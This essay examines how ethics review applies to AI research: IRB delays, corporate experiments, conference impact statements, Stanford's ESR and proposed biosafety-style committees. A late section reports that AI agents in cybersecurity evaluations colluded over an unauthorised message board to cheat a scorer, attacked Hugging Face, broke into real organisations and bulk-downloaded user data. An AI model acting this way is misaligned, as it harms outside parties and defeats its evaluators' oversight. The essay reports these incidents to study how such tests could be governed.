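Other safety studies test whether AI helps beginners with tasks that someone could use to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that was not significant. Newer models have since surpassed those in the trial, so researchers will need to repeat this kind of work. A board can check the laboratory's safety, the training and the consent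 form, but it is less able to judge whether a participant might later misuse the skills, because the people at risk would be outside the study.

### The case against review

Critics of IRBs think the system's burdens outweigh its benefits. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that regulators extended rules designed for medicine to the social sciences without understanding those fields or showing that the rules were needed there. Carl Schneider, a law professor, contends in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards do more harm than good even in medicine. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, wants to repair the system. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), he describes boards that delay valuable research over trivial risks and worry too much about protecting their institutions.

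There is evidence for complaints that IRBs are slow and inconsistent. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes the review of one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

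That study is twenty years old and concerned medical clinics. Since 2020, the Common Rule has also required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board, which removes much of the duplication. The evidence on delay is weaker for AI. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, write that boards struggle to keep pace with AI projects and that this delays reviews, but this is the judgement of people who work in the field rather than a measurement of the delays.

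Even a moderate delay matters more in studies of AI because the models keep changing. Google replaced one of the models in Costello and colleagues' last experiment while they were still collecting data. A team that waited 286 days for approval might test a model that hardly anyone still used.

Exemption is the obvious way to avoid delay for short studies of consenting adults, but it works only if institutions decide quickly and researchers don't claim it for riskier studies. For longer projects, Eto and colleagues propose three stages of review, based on how mature an AI project is and how much it could affect people. Researchers would not have to answer questions early on that make sense only for a finished product, and the project would face new checks as it developed. This would also help with studies that change after approval, as the Reddit experiment did, although researchers would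 still have to report the changes.

Lack of expertise is harder to fix. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), released in September, warns that many ethics committees are short of the knowledge, training and staff to review AI research. In one of its case studies, a committee reviewed a plan to record 25 teenagers being treated for depression and related disorders, so that a company could look for signs of illness in their voices. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and whether the algorithm might retain identifying data. WHO lists questions the committee could also have discussed, including how to protect consent among such vulnerable teenagers and whether 25 people were enough to show anything.

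Those missing questions concern consent and sound design, which are a committee's ordinary work, rather than AI. A committee can become so absorbed in data and contracts that it neglects this work. The case gives some support to Whitney's complaint about institutions protecting themselves, though the committee's questions about access to the recordings also protected the teenagers.

American rules already allow boards to invite outside specialists to advise them. McKee also suggests that researchers ask colleagues for comments, because a committee may not know what the latest models can do. For example, colleagues could tell a board that a chatbot is likely to invent personal experiences. They are less suited to deciding whether the study is fair to participants, especially if they want to run similar studies themselves.

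Independent researchers may have no board to ask, which is a more basic problem. They can pay a commercial one, but a board that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, sent boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical product. One commercial board approved it and two others rejected it. The test showed that a researcher could shop around for approval, though not that all commercial boards would sell it.

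To address these problems, WHO suggests that funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to data share the work with ethics committees, since AI lets researchers produce studies fast enough to overwhelm ethics committees if everything is sent to them. It also recommends better training for researchers, and calls its proposals a starting point. Spreading the work would catch some projects that no committee sees, but a study usually reaches a journal too late to protect participants, and a researcher who answers to all five bodies may face a slower process than before.

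Defenders of IRBs also have incomplete evidence. The GAO reported in 2023 that federal agencies had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect people effectively. Critics have better figures on the burdens of review, because days spent waiting are easier to count than harms prevented, but these figures do not show that the benefits are small.

### What companies may do without a board

A university researcher may wait months for IRB approval to show a chatbot to 200 people, while a company can change a chatbot used by millions in a day. The best-known dispute over this difference concerns a Facebook experiment. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without asking them, to see whether showing fewer positive or negative posts would affect what they wrote. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*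 (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that users' own posts shifted in the direction of what they had seen, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point in the share of emotional words.

Jeffrey Hancock worked at Cornell University, which said its IRB did not need to review the study. Facebook had run the experiment, and Hancock had seen only the results and no data that identified individuals, so the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on human subjects. This was a reasonable reading of the federal rule, but it left the users with less protection than they would have had if Hancock had run the experiment himself.

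Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, defended experiments of this kind in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without knowing how its choices affected them. A company that imposes an untested change on everyone exposes more people to unknown effects than one that tries it on some of them first, yet it is the experiment that provokes outrage. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues later found that participants often disapproved of a randomised comparison even when they accepted either policy on its own (*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, 2019).

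WHO describes a medical case that illustrates her point. A health records company released an AI tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals across the United States used it. Independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for nearly one in five of all hospital patients. The company disputed this but later released a new version. A proper trial before release would have put fewer patients at risk.

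Meyer's argument works best when a company could reasonably give everyone either of the versions it is testing. It doesn't justify an experiment with a chatbot that poses as a rape survivor, because nobody should release that chatbot. The argument also supports testing without settling who should check the tests.

That matters because companies often measure what suits them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that small-scale user tests had looked good, while some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The user tests showed that people liked the new version, but an outside reviewer might have asked whether it was good for them, particularly lonely or delusional users.

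According to WHO, companies may treat a study of how people respond to an experimental chatbot as product improvement and never submit it to a review committee, and a committee that did see it might agree that the study was outside its remit. Some companies have set up their own review bodies. McKee lists the Ethics Review Program at Microsoft Research, which began in 2013, and the Institutional Review Committee at Google DeepMind, which began in 2019. An internal committee can know the models well and see a project early. But McKee also says that reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, which is a hard standard for a company's own employees to meet.

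The EU's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from companies. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The company must submit a plan to a national authority, and if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The company must also obtain participants' informed consent and let them leave at any time without giving a reason. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these articles to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Articles 60 and 61.

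The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence how people vote, so a company testing a campaign chatbot on European voters would normally need their consent. The list doesn't include ordinary chatbots, so these articles don't require a company to get its customers' consent before testing whether a more flattering assistant keeps them talking longer.

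## Who reviews harm to people outside the study?

Consent and debriefing protect the people who take part in a study. Research can also hurt people outside the study if someone misuses the findings or the experiment goes wrong. IRBs have little role in reviewing either kind of harm.

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, a board weighing a study's risks against its benefits should not count the "possible long-range effects" of using the findings, including misuse, among the risks (quoted in Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues 2021, *ESR*). The regulation gives influence on public policy as an example. Without this rule, board members could block a study because they disliked the policies its results might support.

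The ban also makes the comparison lopsided, because a board can count new knowledge as a benefit but can't count the dangers of that knowledge as a risk. If a team discovers a cheap way to make a chatbot more persuasive, the board may treat the discovery as a benefit but must ignore the risk that a propagandist will use it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that boards also have no authority over what others do with research after publication.

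Harm to bystanders during an experiment also goes unreviewed, because the approval criteria concern risks to subjects. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the damage is immediate, so the bar on considering long-range effects doesn't apply, but the stranger isn't a subject. A study with no human subjects doesn't need a board's approval at all.

### Asking authors about consequences

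AI researchers have tried to deal with misuse through their conferences, where they publish much of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a broader-impact statement on the good and bad effects the work might have on society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) describe the conference's ethics review in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets.

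Thirteen papers is a tiny share of more than 11,000 submissions, though the count excludes any flagged papers with weak technical reviews. But the conference rejected or demanded changes to 11 of the 13, so the advisers' review mattered for the few papers that reached them.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and in recent versions they briefly justify each answer. The questions cover harmful effects on society, safeguards on the release of risky models or data, and IRB approval for work with human participants. Answering "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. Technical reviewers can flag a submission for separate ethics reviewers, who assess it and can recommend changes. The conference's programme chairs make the final decision.

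Prunkl and colleagues give several reasons to ask authors such questions. Authors know the limits of their methods and can often see applications before outsiders do. An early warning gives governments more time to respond, and researchers who have to think about consequences may choose different projects. The statements could also show where researchers disagree about a risk.

The same paper has a longer list of doubts. Even specialists struggle to predict how people will use a general-purpose technique, and computer scientists are rarely trained to do so. Authors rushing to meet a deadline have little reason to spend time on a passage that hardly affects whether their paper is accepted, and those at companies may feel pressure to play down risks. A reassuring but shallow statement could leave readers feeling safer than they should.

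An earlier experiment by a British research funder supports some of these doubts. The funder asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or social risks in their grant applications. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Applicants later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which suggests that researchers need help answering such questions.

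Conference review also comes after researchers have finished the work. In 2015, a networking conference considered a paper by researchers who had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge. The organisers published it with a note about the ethical controversy, but by then nobody could ask those people for permission. The delay matters less when the concern is misuse, because a conference can still persuade researchers to leave out a dangerous dataset or method. But even that may be too late, because many AI researchers post their papers online before a conference has accepted them.

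### Review before the money arrives

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), set up in 2020, asks similar questions before a project begins. A Stanford institute that funds AI research won't release a grant until the applicants have completed this review.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal that describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains what they will do about those risks. The funder chooses proposals on their merits. At least two academics from a review panel then read each chosen proposal, usually one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from one to five. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some and asks other applicants to respond in writing or at a meeting, sometimes more than once. It then makes a recommendation to the funder,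 which keeps the final decision.

The requirement to propose a remedy came from experience. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

In its first year, the ESR considered 41 proposals. It sent back 16 (39%), made up of all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller seed grants. It eventually supported all 41 projects. One returned proposal was for a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The researchers had promised to take privacy seriously without explaining how. After discussions with the panel, they agreed to describe the privacy protections and their importance in every paper from the project. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

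Researchers on 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to use the ESR again, though 37% of those who didn't have to revise their plans would use it again only if required. Fifty-eight per cent thought it had influenced their project's design. Because the sample was small, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives a wide 95% confidence interval for that figure, from 37% to 77%.

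Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change to their work, but six others were at too early a stage to do so and expected the process to shape it. One team reorganised its research question around privacy. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of ethics review, which may have made the responses more favourable. The evaluation measured what researchers thought and did, so it can't show whether the ESR prevented any harm.

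On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised issues that researchers had missed, most often about harm to particular groups.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering more than $67 million in funding, according to a submission by Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the projects. Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, then realised someone could use its tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

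This kind of review takes time and needs experts from several fields. The Stanford group suggests that a funder could save effort by adding one or two people to its existing panels. But a funder can influence only researchers who want its money, so it has no such influence over a company that pays for its own work.

### When a finding may be too dangerous to publish

A panel that reads a grant proposal can't know what the researchers will discover. A team testing a model's safeguards might find a simple way around them and then have to decide how much to publish. Withholding details could prevent misuse, but a laboratory could also use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

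*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee to review each decision to withhold such material. When the knowledge is proprietary, companies could use their own safety staff instead of an outside expert, but for claims above the lowest tiers they would also need a named external reviewer. Claims in the highest tier would go to a formal body like an IRB, with permanent members and recorded minutes. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would reconsider contested decisions.

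The proposal would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a bad decision. Companies would still make much of the initial judgement about what is dangerous, and an outside reviewer would depend on them for information.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the cybersecurity evaluations the models were undergoing. In these evaluations, testers ask a model to attack a practice target to measure its hacking ability. Developers need such tests to learn what a criminal could do with a model.

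In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

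Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving its Claude models, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faulted the models, which pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to discount evidence that their targets were real.

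An IRB would almost certainly have had no role in any of these tests, because the testers were studying software and the companies were not running federally funded studies of people. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company. Obtaining identifiable private information can turn research into human-subjects research, but the testers did not intend to study those users or plan to collect their data, so they would have had nothing about the users to submit for approval.

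Sending the tests to an IRB anyway would not have helped much. Its members might have asked good questions about privacy, but few would have known how to check whether a computer network was isolated.

### A committee modelled on biosafety

Institutional biosafety committees deal with a problem much closer to this one. They grew out of the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists feared altered organisms might escape, so they agreed to pause some of the work while they devised precautions.

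A biosafety committee considers how dangerous an organism is and what containment it needs. The rules divide organisms into four risk groups. The committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and must also include a biosafety officer if the institution does high-containment work. Some experiments need approval before they start, others only require researchers to notify the committee when they start, and low-risk work may be exempt.

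A similar committee could have asked who had checked that the test environments were offline and who would watch the models while they worked. It could also have asked which systems the models were allowed to attack, since none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified this. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so anyone monitoring it would have had time to intervene.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Before the test, a committee could have questioned the decision to allow internet access, but it would have caught a misconfiguration only if someone had inspected the equipment.

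Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) proposed such a body years before these incidents. Local committees would judge the risks of individual AI projects to people, animals, the environment and national security. They would sort projects into four risk groups with matching containment rules, and refer the most dangerous work to a federal committee. Jordan wanted clear risk categories partly because IRBs, which lack them, can reach very different decisions about similar studies. AI experts would have real power on the local committees, and a public register would list the projects under review. The committees would not decide whether AI research in general was worthwhile.

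Her approach fits these tests better than IRB review does, but an AI model is harder to sort into a risk group than a familiar virus. Testers run evaluations because they don't know what a new model can do, and Anthropic's own checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. A committee would have to assume a model might be more capable than expected and require strong containment until tests showed otherwise.

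A committee also couldn't examine every run, since Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. It could instead approve a whole class of tests on the same equipment and require a new check whenever someone changed the network, the model's permissions or the outside partner. An approval form alone would have been little use in the misconfiguration cases, because those models were already supposed to be offline.

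Giving reviewers authority is a harder problem. Federal biosafety rules apply to most institutions as a condition of research funding, as the Common Rule does, so a similar system for AI might not cover a company that pays for its own evaluations. Jordan's federal committee would need explicit authorisation from Congress.

Other proposals would have governments set security standards and investigate failures without requiring a committee to approve each project. In an August 2026 analysis for the think tank CSIS, Mehta calls for enforceable containment standards and compulsory reporting of breaches during testing, according to a summary in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*. METR wants independent investigators to find the causes of AI misbehaviour and judge whether a company's planned remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

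The Hugging Face investigation was much narrower. Its three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but their agreement with the company excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and how it planned to fix the problems. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

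Investigators can find mistakes that a committee would miss, and companies can use the findings to make the next test safer. But investigations begin only after people outside the study have been harmed, and these depended on companies agreeing to let investigators in.

### When the AI is the subject

A more speculative proposal would apply IRB-like rules to protect the AI systems used in experiments. If some AIs can suffer, researchers should avoid causing them needless distress. Treating them honestly might also make a future AI with harmful goals more willing to cooperate with humans. Researchers could monitor models for signs of distress, explain afterwards that a frightening scenario was not real, or let a model refuse a small share of experiments. The proposal's author doesn't want to impose such rules immediately and worries that a lot of red tape would harm safety research. A deceptive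 model could refuse the tests most likely to expose it, and banning researchers from ever deceiving models would make many tests pointless. The author would accept a voluntary policy inside AI companies as a start.
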